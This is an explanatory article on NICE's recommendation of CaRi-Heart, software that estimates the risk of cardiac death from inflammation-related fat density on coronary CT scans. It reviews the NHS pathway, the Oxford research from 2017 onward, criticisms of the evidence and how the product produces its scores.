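# NICE's recommendation of CaRi-Heart, an AI that estimates cardiac risk from heart scans

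## Chest pain, heart scans and what NICE decides

CaRi-Heart is software that analyses a CT scan of the heart and estimates a person's risk of dying from heart disease. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the public body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. On 2 December 2026 it recommended CaRi-Heart for everyone who has such a scan after chest pain, according to the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Oxford's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. Caristo Diagnostics, a University of Oxford spin-out company, sells the software, and the centre helped to back the research behind it. NICE had considered CaRi-Heart once before, in *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (9 March 2023), when it declined to recommend the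 software for NHS care and limited its use to research.

### Plaque, narrowing and rupture

The coronary arteries, on the surface of the heart, supply its muscle with blood. In coronary artery disease, fatty deposits called plaques build up on the inner walls of these arteries and narrow them. When physical effort or strong emotion makes the heart work harder, a narrowed artery cannot deliver enough blood, and the person feels chest pain, or angina. Stable angina comes on with exertion and eases with rest. Some people have breathlessness, palpitations or nausea instead, and some have no symptoms before diagnosis. *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), in which NICE set the scope of the second evaluation, cites estimates that 2.3 million people in the UK live with the disease, about 1.5 million of them men, and that it causes around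 63,000 deaths a year. Smoking, high cholesterol, high blood pressure, diabetes and a family history raise the risk.

A heart attack can happen without a severe narrowing of the artery. Over time a plaque may become inflamed and rupture, causing a blood clot to form. If the clot blocks the artery, the heart muscle beyond it dies for lack of blood, and the person may die suddenly. A plaque too small to cause angina or give a cardiologist reason to widen the artery can still rupture. During the first evaluation, clinical experts told NICE's committee that some people whom doctors had assessed as free of coronary artery disease later had a heart attack.

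A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain therefore has to find out whether a narrowed artery explains the pain and how likely the patient is to have a heart attack in the coming years. The NHS pathway focuses on the narrowing.

### The NHS pathway for stable chest pain

Most people with stable chest pain start with a GP, who can refer them to a hospital, often to a rapid access chest pain clinic. Others arrive through urgent and emergency care, or are already seeing a cardiologist. The clinician judges from the history and examination whether the pain looks like angina. If it looks like typical or atypical angina, NICE's guideline on chest pain recommends CT coronary angiography (CTCA) as the first test. The guideline also recommends the scan for people whose pain does not look like angina but whose resting electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows certain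 abnormalities.

For a CTCA, staff usually inject a dye into a vein so that the coronary arteries stand out on the CT images. The images show plaque and how far it narrows each artery. In invasive coronary angiography, a doctor threads a thin tube through the wrist or groin to the heart and injects dye directly into the coronary arteries. NICE reserves this procedure mainly for people whose less invasive tests were inconclusive.

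A patient's care after a CTCA depends largely on how much the coronary arteries have narrowed. Doctors usually count coronary disease as significant when plaque has reduced the diameter of at least one major artery by 70% or more, or that of the left main coronary artery by 50% or more. They diagnose patients with this degree of narrowing with stable angina. Treatment begins with a short-acting nitrate for immediate relief and a beta-blocker or calcium-channel blocker to keep the pain from returning. Patients also take drugs to prevent a heart attack. A small proportion have a procedure to restore blood flow, either a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery.

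Sometimes the scan shows a narrowing but does not make clear whether the heart muscle is getting enough blood. The clinic should then offer a functional test, such as an ultrasound of the heart under stress or a scan that traces blood flow through the muscle. If these tests are inconclusive too, the next step is invasive angiography. NICE also advises hospitals to consider HeartFlow FFRCT, software that estimates from the CTCA images how far a narrowing impedes blood flow. The pathway therefore already includes software that draws further information from an existing CTCA, but HeartFlow assesses narrowings, while CaRi-Heart estimates future risk.

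Around 300,000 people a year have a CTCA in England, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre. NICE cites a large UK cohort study in which about 81% of those scanned had no obstructive coronary artery disease, though it does not state how much narrowing the study counted as obstructive. If the same share held across England, that would be about 243,000 people a year. Hospitals usually reassure patients without obstructive disease and discharge them to their GP, with limited follow-up.

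For many people without obstructive disease, the reassurance is justified. As a group, however, they can still account for a large share of later heart attacks because there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have the scan and 200 have obstructive disease. If 15% of those 200 have a heart attack over the next ten years, that makes 30 people. If 5% of the other 800 do, that makes 40. A hospital that concentrated its preventive treatment on the 200 would miss more than half of the heart attacks. If it treated all of the other 800 intensively, 760 of them would be people who were not going to have a heart attack in that period. This is why there is interest in a test that could identify the people at highest risk among the 800.

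The clinical experts who advised NICE on the scope said that doctors do not consistently use the information about risk that an ordinary CTCA already provides in people without obstructive disease. This includes the amount of calcium in the arteries and the extent and character of the plaque. The experts described the care of these patients after the scan as variable and often suboptimal. Some of the benefit that a new risk score might bring could therefore also come from better use of the reports that hospitals already have. NICE chose to compare CaRi-Heart with current practice, which combines the routine CTCA report on narrowing and plaque, the patient's conventional risk factors, and the doctor's judgement.

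### Statins and QRISK3

The main preventive drugs are statins, which reduce the risk of heart attack and stroke by lowering cholesterol. Doctors call treatment primary prevention if the patient has not yet had a cardiovascular event, and secondary prevention if the patient has. For secondary prevention, NICE recommends high-intensity statin treatment. If a patient's cholesterol stays above target on the highest dose they can tolerate, the doctor can consider adding another cholesterol-lowering drug, such as ezetimibe or a PCSK9 inhibitor. Other options are aspirin, ACE inhibitors to lower blood pressure, stopping smoking, more exercise and a better diet.

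None of these drugs is primarily a treatment for inflammation. European cardiology guidelines list colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, as an option for secondary prevention, but the experts told NICE that UK doctors do not use it widely for this purpose and that the evidence for it is still limited. So a patient with an inflamed coronary artery would mostly receive the same drugs as other high-risk patients, perhaps earlier or at a higher dose.

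Deciding who needs a statin for primary prevention is difficult because most people who take one would not have had a heart attack anyway. NHS GPs use QRISK3, a calculator that estimates a person's percentage chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from clinical facts such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. It needs no scan, so it is practical to use across a whole GP practice.

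QRISK3 suits people in a chest pain clinic less well, because it is for people who mostly have no symptoms. People sent for a CTCA typically have a higher risk than the general population, since a doctor referred them for their symptoms or risk factors. QRISK3 also leaves out the scan's findings, so two people of the same age and sex with identical clinical histories get the same result, even if the CTCA has shown plaque in several arteries of one and none in the other.

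People with some plaque but no severe narrowing also fall between the two kinds of prevention. They have not had a heart attack but have visible disease in their arteries, and the experts reported that doctors differ over which approach to follow. Standard care has also changed since NICE's first decision on CaRi-Heart. NICE updated its guideline on cardiovascular risk and cholesterol-lowering treatment nine months later, in December 2023, according to its *Review decision* (2025).

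Comparing QRISK3 with CaRi-Heart also needs some care because a 10% result means something different in each. QRISK3 gives the risk of a heart attack or stroke, fatal or not, over ten years, while CaRi-Heart gives the risk of cardiac death over eight.

### Permission to sell and advice to use

Before selling a medical device in the UK, a company must meet legal requirements for safety and performance, under a system that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees. CaRi-Heart has the necessary marking for use in adults aged 30 to 80 whom a doctor has referred for CTCA, and it was on sale in the UK before the December recommendation. The US Food and Drug Administration has also authorised it.

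Separately from such permission, NICE considers whether the NHS should spend money on a product. Its committees ask whether a technology improves patients' health compared with the care they would otherwise get, and whether the improvement justifies the cost. A device can be lawful to sell and work as its maker describes, yet fail either test. NICE assesses devices, diagnostic tests and software, including artificial intelligence, through its HealthTech programme, which combined three older programmes in July 2025.

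How much evidence a committee needs depends on the type of assessment. In 2023 CaRi-Heart went through an early value assessment, a quicker review for promising products with limited evidence. NICE has since renamed this early-use assessment, and *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out the current rules. Reviewers may shorten the usual literature search, need not appraise every study in full, and may rely on simplified economic models. The committee then asks whether the product has a "plausible potential" to meet a need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS could manage the risks of using it early. If so, hospitals can use the product while further evidence is collected, normally for up to three years, after which NICE can assess it again. NICE instead restricted CaRi-Heart to research, chiefly because it was unclear which treatment should follow a result and whether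 patients would be better off.

The 2026 evaluation assessed CaRi-Heart for routine use, for which plausible potential is no longer enough. The committee examines clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness, and can decide that a product can be used, that it can be used for a limited period while evidence accumulates (in exceptional cases), that more research is needed, or that the NHS should not use it. NICE (2025), the programme manual, defines "can be used" as meaning that there is enough evidence of benefit and value for money for the NHS to fund the technology and make it routinely available. The committee can restrict such a recommendation to certain patients or settings. It may also ask for more robust evidence where a product would have a large effect on NHS resources, which is readily relevant to CaRi-Heart because 300,000 people a year could be eligible for the test.

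Even a full recommendation of this type does not guarantee that every hospital will buy the product. NICE expects health professionals to take its guidance fully into account, but HealthTech guidance carries no funding requirement, according to a September 2025 paper for NICE's board. Sam Roberts, NICE's chief executive, told Digital Health in *NICE welcomes the equal treatment of health tech with medicines* that, until then, only medicines had a clear route to funding after a NICE recommendation. The government plans to extend technology appraisals, the NICE evaluations that bring such funding, to selected devices and digital tools.

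### How researchers measure prediction and value

The evidence for CaRi-Heart comes from studies that followed people for years after a heart scan and from economic models that estimate the effects of earlier treatment.

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups. If 20 in every 1,000 people with inflamed arteries die each year, against 10 in every 1,000 without, the hazard ratio is about 2. The ratio doesn't show how common the event is. It would also be about 2 if the death rates were 2 and 1 in 1,000, but a treatment that removed the difference would then save a tenth as many lives.

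Discrimination is how well a score separates people who will have an event from people who will not. Researchers usually report it as the AUC or C-statistic. In its simplest form, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who survived. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A risk score is well calibrated if its percentages match how often the event happens. If it gives each of 1,000 people a 5% risk, for example, about 50 of them will have the event. A score can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Doubling everyone's estimated risk would make every percentage wrong but leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. A doctor who starts a statin above a certain level of risk relies on the percentage, so good discrimination in a study does not establish that the right patients will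 cross that threshold.

To judge value for money, NICE measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count both longer life and better health. One QALY is one year in full health, or two years in a state of health that people rate as half as good. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it brings. Suppose a scan analysis and the treatment that follows from it cost an extra £480 per person tested and bring an average of 0.02 QALYs, about a week in full health. The ICER is then £24,000 per QALY. The average would be the same if one person in 500 gained ten years in full health and the other 499 gained nothing, which is closer to how prevention works.

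In HealthTech guidance, NICE generally regards an ICER below £20,000 per QALY as good value. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee needs an increasingly strong case, considering how certain the estimate is, what benefits the model has left out, and the effect on health inequalities. Above £30,000, the case must be stronger still. In April 2026, after a government decision, NICE raised the range for technology appraisals to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026). NICE said that the change did not yet apply to its other guidance and that it was waiting for further detail from the government. Under these rules, an ICER of £24,000 would fall below the lower threshold for a new medicine but above it for software like CaRi-Heart.

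## Measuring inflammation in the fat around the arteries (2017 to 2019)

An ordinary CTCA shows plaque and narrowing, but not whether the artery wall is inflamed. Blood tests such as C-reactive protein can detect inflammation in the body, but not whether it is in the coronary arteries. A University of Oxford group led by the cardiologist Charalambos Antoniades looked for signs of this inflammation in the fat around the arteries, which every CTCA already records.

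Researchers had mostly thought that inflammation in this fat helped cause coronary disease by harming the artery beside it. The Oxford group proposed that signals also travel from the artery into the fat. If so, changes in the fat would reveal inflammation in the artery.

### How an inflamed artery changes the fat around it

Fat tissue contains immature cells, called preadipocytes, which normally grow into adipocytes, large cells full of lipid (stored fat). An inflamed artery wall releases cytokines, proteins that carry inflammatory signals between cells. Some of these diffuse into the surrounding fat, where they make the preadipocytes multiply but stop them from maturing. The cells next to the artery are then smaller and contain less lipid. *Atherosclerosis affecting fat* (Antoniades, Kotanidis and Berman, 2019) describes a second effect, in which the same cytokines make fat cells break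 down their stored lipid. Both effects leave the tissue with less lipid and proportionally more water.

A CT scanner can detect this change because lipid absorbs X-rays less strongly than water. CT images record absorption in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and fat below 0. As a simplified example, if pure lipid measured −100 HU and everything else in the tissue measured 0, tissue that is 85% lipid would measure −85 HU and tissue that is 70% lipid would measure −70 HU. A less negative number is therefore a sign of inflammation.

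### The 2017 experiments

In *Detecting human coronary inflammation by imaging perivascular fat*, Antonopoulos, Sanna and colleagues (2017) first tested whether an inflamed artery has this effect on fat cells. Fresh coronary arteries are hard to obtain from living patients, so the team used small pieces of aorta removed during bypass operations. They kept the pieces alive for a week, some of them with angiotensin II, a hormone that inflames artery tissue. They then washed the hormone off and grew each piece beside preadipocytes from around the same patient's right coronary artery. The preadipocytes beside inflamed aorta stored the least lipid, those beside untreated aorta stored more, and those growing alone stored the most. Three cytokines that the inflamed aorta had produced in larger amounts (interleukin-6, TNF-alpha and interferon-gamma) also reduced lipid storage when the team added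 them directly to preadipocytes. Each comparison of stored lipid used only six or seven samples.

The team next tested whether CT values follow the maturity of fat cells. They collected fat from 453 people having heart surgery, from under the skin of the chest, inside the chest and the surface of the heart. They scanned the samples and measured the activity of two genes, *CEBPA* and *FABP4*, that become more active as fat cells mature. In all three kinds of fat, samples in which these genes were more active had lower CT values. Among 44 biopsies, those with larger cells also had lower values. A subgroup of 105 patients also had a CTCA, and the CT values of the fat in their bodies correlated with those of the samples.

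Antonopoulos and colleagues compared fat attached to the right coronary artery with fat about 2 cm away in the same patients, using only 6 to 12 pairs of samples. The fat cells next to the artery were smaller, and their maturity genes were less active. Yet the nearer fat had no more cytokine activity and no more macrophages, the immune cells that gather in inflamed tissue. The team concluded that the signal holding back the fat cells' maturation came from the artery, not from inflammation in the fat itself.

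They then examined the CTCA images of 273 people, 156 of whom had significant coronary disease, defined as a narrowing of more than 50%. The CT value of the fat around the right coronary artery fell steadily from the artery wall out to 20 mm. Close to the wall, it was higher in people with coronary disease than in people without, but at 20 mm the two groups did not differ, which suggests a local effect. Values also varied among people with no plaque, for whom a measure of inflammation would add most to the usual report.

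The last group had recently had heart attacks. The team scanned ten of them within 72 hours, after doctors had put a stent into the ruptured plaque. Fat around the ruptured plaque measured about 8.8 HU higher than fat around the stretch of artery just before it. A stent can distort a CT image, so the researchers also examined seven other stented plaques in the same patients and older stents in people with stable disease. The increase was larger around the ruptured plaques than around the other stented plaques or the older stents. Five of the heart attack patients had a second scan five weeks later, and the values around their ruptured plaques had fallen, while those of five stable patients had not changed. Calcium in an artery does not disappear when treatment works, so a measure that can fall again would be useful for following patients, but five patients are far too few to establish how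 much it falls.

The study had no data on whether people with high values went on to have heart attacks or die. Antonopoulos and colleagues called this its main limitation and said the values still needed testing across different scanners. They had already applied for a UK patent on the method.

### Calculating the fat attenuation index

The Oxford group called its measure the fat attenuation index (FAI). Attenuation is how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. In *Non-invasive detection of coronary inflammation using computed tomography* (2018), Oikonomou, Marwan and colleagues explained how to calculate the FAI for each of the three main coronary arteries.

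An analyst first marks a 40 mm stretch of each of three coronary arteries. In the right coronary artery, the stretch starts 10 mm from the artery's origin, because the first 10 mm lies too close to the aorta. In the left anterior descending and left circumflex arteries, it is the first 40 mm. The method leaves out the left main artery, whose length varies from person to person.

The next step is to define the perivascular fat as the fat within one artery diameter of the artery's outer wall. Around an artery 4 mm wide, this region is a sleeve 4 mm thick and 40 mm long, with a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres. The limit is a convention. Antonopoulos and colleagues noted that perivascular fat has no clear biological boundary.

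Within the sleeve, the software counts a voxel (a small block of the CT image) as fat only if its value is from −190 to −30 HU. This excludes muscle, blood and small vessels, which have higher values. The FAI is the average value of the remaining voxels. In the 2018 study, the researchers weighted this average to correct for technical factors such as the voltage of the X-ray tube. These factors and the width of the artery explained about 5% of the variation between people. CaRi-Heart later extended the correction.

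A simplified example leaves the weighting aside and uses two invented patients with five fat voxels each, though a real scan has a very large number. Patient A's voxels measure −105, −95, −85, −75 and −65 HU, which gives an FAI of −85 HU. Patient B's measure −90, −78, −68, −58 and −46 HU, which gives an FAI of −68 HU. Patient B has the higher FAI and so, if the theory is right, the more inflamed artery. A sixth voxel at +35 HU would not affect either result because it falls outside the range. A voxel at −20 HU would also be excluded, even if it was fat that had lost most of its lipid, so the index may understate a very severe change.

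### CRISP-CT and the risk of cardiac death

The 2018 study, known as CRISP-CT, tested whether a high FAI predicts death. Oikonomou and colleagues used the scans of everyone who had undergone CTCA at two hospitals over several years, except for the 6% to 9% they had to exclude. Analysts in Oxford measured the FAI without knowing what had happened to the patients. The team used the patients from Erlangen, Germany, to find a cut-off value, then tested it on those from Cleveland in the United States. The hospitals had collected the data on deaths as time passed, but the researchers planned the FAI analysis afterwards.

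| | Erlangen (derivation) | Cleveland (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,872 | 2,040 |
| Median age | 62 | 53 |
| Median follow-up | 72 months | 54 months |
| Share with a narrowing of 50% or more | 25% | 14% |
| Confirmed cardiac deaths | 26 | 48 |
| Mean FAI (standard deviation) | −75.1 HU (8.6) | −77.0 HU (8.5) |
| Hazard ratio for cardiac death, per standard deviation | 2.15 (1.33 to 3.48) | 2.06 (1.50 to 2.83) |
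| Hazard ratio for cardiac death, FAI of −70.1 HU or higher | 9.04 (3.35 to 24.40) | 5.62 (2.90 to 10.88) |

*FAI around the right coronary artery; 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The hazard ratios are adjusted for age, sex, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, the volume of fat around the heart, the extent of coronary disease and the number of high-risk plaque features. In both cities, the rate of cardiac death roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the FAI (about 8.5 HU). Results were similar for the left anterior descending artery. Around the left circumflex artery, the link with cardiac death was weaker and could have been due to chance. FAI values around the right coronary and left anterior descending arteries correlated so strongly that the team used the right coronary artery alone to represent all three.

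Risk stayed fairly flat at the low end of the scale and then climbed steeply, so the researchers divided people into two groups at −70.1 HU, the value that best separated the people in Erlangen who died of heart disease from the rest. Patient A, at −85 HU, is below this cut-off, and patient B, at −68 HU, is above it.

The Erlangen hazard ratio of 9.04 is probably too high, because the team chose the cut-off to fit those same 26 deaths. The Cleveland figure of 5.62 is a fairer test, and the lower end of its confidence interval is still 2.9. The absolute risk was modest even above the cut-off, where about 6% of people in Erlangen died of heart disease within six years, compared with 0.5% of those below it. The cut-off also missed about a third of the cardiac deaths in Erlangen and nearly half of those in Cleveland.

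Oikonomou and colleagues also tested how much the FAI improves predictions based on risk factors and a careful reading of the scan. Adding it raised the AUC for cardiac death from 0.913 to 0.962 in Erlangen and from 0.763 to 0.838 in Cleveland. The Cleveland hospital had also recorded 23 heart attacks. People above the cut-off had them at about five times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 5.08, 1.89 to 13.61).

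Another result suggested that treatment might lower the risk. A high FAI clearly predicted cardiac death among people whose treatment stayed the same after the scan (hazard ratio 18.71, 2.01 to 174.04), but not among those whose doctors advised them to start a statin or aspirin (2.85, 0.44 to 18.49). The confidence intervals are so wide that the two groups may not differ, and doctors had chosen whom to treat. The researchers called for randomised trials.

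### Texture patterns in the same fat

The FAI averages thousands of voxels, which discards any information about how they are arranged. A uniform grey region and a speckled one can have the same average. Radiomics is the practice of calculating hundreds of measures of such patterns from a medical image. Oikonomou, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied it to the fat around the coronary arteries in *A novel machine learning-derived radiotranscriptomic signature of perivascular fat*.

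The researchers began with fat samples from 167 people having heart surgery, comparing the CT features with the activity of genes for inflammation, scarring (fibrosis) and small blood vessels. Average density was the best indicator of inflammation. Adding texture improved the detection of scarring and blood vessels, but not of inflammation. The samples came from under the skin at the incision, so applying these results to the fat around the arteries is an assumption.

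The team then studied 101 people who had a major adverse cardiac event (cardiac death or a non-fatal heart attack) within five years and 101 similar people who did not. They trained a machine-learning model on the scans of four-fifths of these people. The model combined 64 features into a score, the fat radiomic profile. In the remaining fifth, the score had an AUC of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.93).

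A larger test used 1,575 people from SCOT-HEART, a Scottish trial of CTCA in patients with chest pain. Adding the texture score to risk factors, calcium, narrowing and plaque features raised the AUC from 0.754 to 0.880, a big improvement but one based on 34 events. The test was also not fully independent. The team had drawn its training cases from a pool of 5,487 people, exactly the number in the two CRISP-CT groups plus these 1,575, so some people with events may well have been in both the training and the test.

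The same study repeated the 2017 heart attack comparison with more patients. Sixteen people had scans within four days of a heart attack and again six months later. Their FAI fell, but their texture score did not change. Oikonomou and colleagues concluded that the FAI reflects active inflammation, which can subside, and that texture reflects lasting damage such as scarring. For the FAI, this is better evidence than the 2017 comparison of five patients, although the patients had drug treatment during the six months and several changes in their bodies could have contributed to the fall.

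### Does the FAI measure inflammation?

The scanner detects the mix of lipid and water in the fat. Researchers infer inflammation of the artery from that mix, and none of the 2017 comparisons tested the inference against inflammation in the coronary wall itself. The abstract of the 2017 paper reports that the FAI has excellent sensitivity (90%) and specificity (100%) for tissue inflammation. Those figures come from fat under the skin of the chest in about 40 people, whom the team also examined with PET, a scan that shows where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar. In the fat on the heart's surface, the FAI had no relation to the PET signal or to the activity of macrophage genes. Antonopoulos and colleagues thought the PET comparison failed there because signal spilled over from the heart muscle, which takes up a lot of sugar. The lack of a relation to macrophage genes fits their theory that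 the fat reacts to the artery without being inflamed itself, but it also means that the direct evidence of inflammation comes from a different kind of fat.

The review *CT Coronary Angiography* (2023) lists inflammation, scarring and the growth of new blood vessels as processes that can alter the density of this fat. The last two can accompany long-standing coronary disease, so a high FAI could partly reflect old damage. The fall in FAI after a heart attack suggests that old damage is not the whole explanation, since scars do not fade in a few months.

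Obesity would tend to have the opposite effect. Fat cells grow as they take on lipid, which lowers the CT value, so obesity could hide an inflamed artery, and a lean person could have a high FAI for harmless reasons. In 2017 the Oxford group found that insulin resistance, which is common in obesity, went with a lower FAI in fat under the skin but not in fat on the heart. It also proposed a second index that compares the fat beside the artery with fat 2 cm away, so that whole-body influences such as obesity would largely cancel out. CRISP-CT used the simpler FAI and adjusted for the volume of fat around the heart. Yamaura, Otsuka and colleagues (2025), in *High levels of pericoronary adipose tissue inflammation are associated with coronary atherosclerosis*, likewise found that the link between fat density and coronary disease did not depend on this volume.

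*Association of Relative Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Attenuation with Coronary Artery Calcification Severity* (2026) examined the composition of the fat around the coronary arteries rather than its volume. It divided the density of that fat by the density of the patient's fat under the skin. This ratio rose with the amount of calcium in the arteries, even after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index, but the raw density had no consistent relation to calcium. These results support the idea that the fat carries a local signal from the artery, but also suggest that the general composition of a person's fat can obscure that signal in the raw density.

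Existing plaque is a harder objection, because plaque and inflammation occur together. In *Patient-Level Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Mean Attenuation* (2024), a study of 466 patients, the fat averaged −77.5 HU in people with soft plaque and −81.7 HU in people with calcified plaque. Fat density rose with the amount of non-calcified plaque and fell with the amount of calcified plaque. The theory predicts this pattern, because soft plaque is more often inflamed, but the same pattern would appear if the FAI were mainly an indirect measure of soft plaque, which software can measure directly on the same scan. CRISP-CT adjusted for the extent of disease and the number of high-risk plaque features, but not for the volume of soft plaque. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between measures of inflammation and later events as contested,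 and cites a comparison in which low-density plaque predicted events better than fat density did (AUC 0.71 against 0.64). The same comparison found that the two measures complement each other, so fat density is unlikely to be only an indirect measure of plaque.

Researchers also disagree about how local the signal is. The 2017 heart attack scans linked it to a single ruptured plaque. In *Pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation as a marker of global coronary inflammation*, Dvinelis, Sakalauske and colleagues (2026) studied 772 people and interpreted the density of the fat as a sign of inflammation across the coronary arteries, not of the danger from any single plaque. The strong correlation between arteries in CRISP-CT fits that view, but it could also come from something unrelated to the arteries that affects all the fat around the heart.

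The Oxford group answered several of its critics in the Lancet, after a larger study in 2024 had intensified the dispute. Chan, Neubauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inflammatory cardiovascular events and coronary artery disease*, call the FAI a "thermometer" of inflammation in the neighbouring artery. Three of the five authors, including Antoniades, are founders, shareholders and directors of Caristo. Their best biological evidence is that the FAI falls with drugs that reduce inflammation. They cite studies of people with psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease, in which it fell with antibody drugs against TNF-alpha and certain interleukins. It also fell with statins, and with an experimental antibody, orticumab, in a small placebo-controlled trial. It did not fall with methotrexate, another psoriasis drug. Obesity or old scarring are unlikely to explain these changes, but a drug might also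 alter fat cells directly, without first reducing inflammation in the artery.

The exchange also covered strokes. In the 2024 study, a high FAI-Score, CaRi-Heart's standardised version of the index, had a hazard ratio of 5.95 for stroke (confidence interval 2.6 to 13.63) but only 1.96 for heart attack (1.2 to 3.2). This is odd because the score is meant to measure inflammation in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart. Chan and colleagues replied that the FAI-Score also captures inflammation in arteries elsewhere, and that the two results are statistically indistinguishable because their confidence intervals overlap. The second argument is weak because intervals that overlap this slightly can still belong to different effects. A rough calculation from the published figures puts these two more than two standard errors apart.

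The critics also questioned how far the FAI-Score is independent of ordinary risk factors. The hazard ratio for the quarter of people with the highest scores, compared with the lowest quarter, was 20.2, but it dropped to 7.83 after adjustment for those factors. Chan and colleagues call the adjustment "an academic exercise", because smoking, diabetes and similar factors do harm partly by inflaming the arteries, so removing their effect removes real inflammation. This is a reasonable account of the biology, but a doctor at a chest pain clinic already knows whether the patient smokes or has diabetes, so the adjusted figure is closer to what the scan analysis adds for that doctor.

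## How CaRi-Heart turns a scan into a risk score (2021 onwards)

In the early studies, the FAI was a research measurement that hospitals could not simply apply to their own patients. The same fat can give different readings on different scanners, so a fixed cut-off such as CRISP-CT's −70.1 HU may not be valid at another hospital. A doctor also cannot tell from an average in HU how likely a patient is to die. CaRi-Heart addresses the first problem with the FAI-Score and the second with CaRi-Heart Risk.

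Antoniades and colleagues Keith Channon, Stefan Neubauer and Cheerag Shirodaria founded Caristo Diagnostics to sell the technology. The company holds an exclusive licence to the patents on FAI analysis. Charity and public money supported the research, and MobiHealthNews called Caristo a British Heart Foundation spin-out when it reported the product's EU approval. Oikonomou, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2021) described the product in *Standardized measurement of coronary inflammation using cardiovascular computed tomography* and tested it on 3,912 people. Twelve of the paper's 18 authors declared ties to Caristo as founders, employees, shareholders, consultants or advisers, and the company supplied the CaRi-Heart analyses.

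### From the hospital to the report

The patient has an ordinary CTCA, and the hospital reports it in the usual way. The hospital then sends the images from its archive to Caristo's cloud system, along with details such as the patient's age, sex and smoking status. The patient needs no further scan or radiation.

A deep-learning network, a program trained on example images, outlines the fat around the heart and the region around each coronary artery. A trained analyst checks the outlines and corrects any errors. The software then calculates the FAI in the three main arteries, converts it to the FAI-Score and estimates the patient's risk. According to NICE's scope, which relied partly on information from the company, the hospital receives the report within 48 hours, in its image archive or as a PDF.

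| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Sending the scan and clinical details | The hospital |
| Outlining the heart, arteries and fat | Deep learning |
| Checking and correcting the outlines | A trained analyst working for Caristo |
| Averaging the fat voxels to get the FAI | Fixed arithmetic |
| Converting the FAI to a FAI-Score and percentile | Statistical correction and reference curves |
| Estimating CaRi-Heart Risk | A model fitted to the records of earlier patients |
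| Deciding on treatment | The doctor and the patient |

CaRi-Heart uses artificial intelligence, in the usual sense of the term, mostly for the outlining. Later papers call the risk model "AI-Risk", but the version that Oikonomou and colleagues tested looks much more like conventional medical statistics. They give no formula for it in the main text, but they checked it with the standard measures for a regression model of survival, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the weighted factors. They also had only 48 cardiac deaths to fit the model to, far too few to train a large neural network.

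The human check makes the result less dependent on the network if different analysts agree. In the 2021 study, three analysts from an Oxford University laboratory agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. These correlations compare different people's readings of the same scan, so they do not show whether one patient would get the same score from two scans on different machines.

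Checking every scan by hand also limits how fast the service can grow. If all 300,000 people who have a CTCA in England each year had the analysis, Caristo's staff would need to check about 1,150 scans every working day. NICE said one possible barrier to wider use was whether the company could keep up its reporting times.

### Why the same fat can give different readings

Only water and air have fixed values on the Hounsfield scale. The reading for fat depends partly on the energy of the X-rays, which the radiographer sets through the tube voltage. At a lower voltage, the same fat gives a reading further below zero. The review *Perivascular Fat* lists other technical influences, including the type of scanner and the software that reconstructs the image. Poor image quality, narrow arteries and unusual coronary anatomy can also interfere with the measurement.

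Small shifts in the FAI matter because it varies little between people. In CRISP-CT its standard deviation was about 8.5 HU. If an unchanged artery measured −72 HU on one scanner and −68 HU on another, the patient would move from the low-risk side of the CRISP-CT cut-off to the high-risk side.

The density reading also varies with the patient's age and sex, and from one artery to another. Obesity can lower it, as the earlier laboratory work suggested, and so hide inflammation.

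The FAI-Score adjusts the FAI for technical settings such as tube voltage, for the way fat lies around each artery, and for age and sex. Unlike the FAI, the score is not measured in HU. In the 2021 study, scores ranged from close to 0 to 96, with higher scores indicating more inflammation. Oikonomou and colleagues do not list body weight among the corrections, though the adjustment for fat distribution may capture some of its effect.

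The correction appears to have helped with the left circumflex artery. In CRISP-CT, the uncorrected FAI around this artery was only weakly linked to cardiac death. In the 2021 study, however, higher FAI-Scores around all three arteries were associated with more cardiac deaths at both hospitals.

The increase in risk per point of the score differed between the two hospitals. Around the right coronary artery, each extra point was associated with a 17% higher rate of cardiac death in Cleveland (hazard ratio 1.17, 1.13 to 1.21) but only a 6% higher rate in Erlangen (1.06, 1.04 to 1.08). Over 12 points, the rate rises more than sixfold in Cleveland and about doubles in Erlangen. These ratios are not adjusted for other risk factors, and the Cleveland patients were younger, so the gap may reflect differences between the patients more than between the scanners.

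### Reading the percentile

FAI-Scores rise with age, so the raw number is hard to interpret on its own. The report therefore plots each artery's score against those of people of the same age and sex.

A 58-year-old woman's report might put her right coronary artery at the 82nd percentile, her left anterior descending at the 91st and her left circumflex at the 60th. The 91st percentile means that the fat around her left anterior descending artery has a higher score than in about 91 in 100 women of her age in the reference group. It does not mean that she has a 91% chance of having an inflamed artery or of dying from one.

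The reference group in 2021 was the 3,912 patients themselves, whose doctors had sent them for a heart scan. The 50th percentile is therefore the middle of a group with suspected heart disease and may not represent a healthy artery. NICE also warns in its scope that the people whose data trained the software may differ from UK patients in ethnicity and social background.

CaRi-Heart reports the highest of the three artery percentiles as the patient's overall result, so high results are more common than the percentile suggests. For each artery, 10% of the reference group is above the 90th percentile. If the three arteries varied independently, 27% would be above it in at least one. The true share is probably between 10% and 27%, because a patient's percentiles tend to be similar across arteries.

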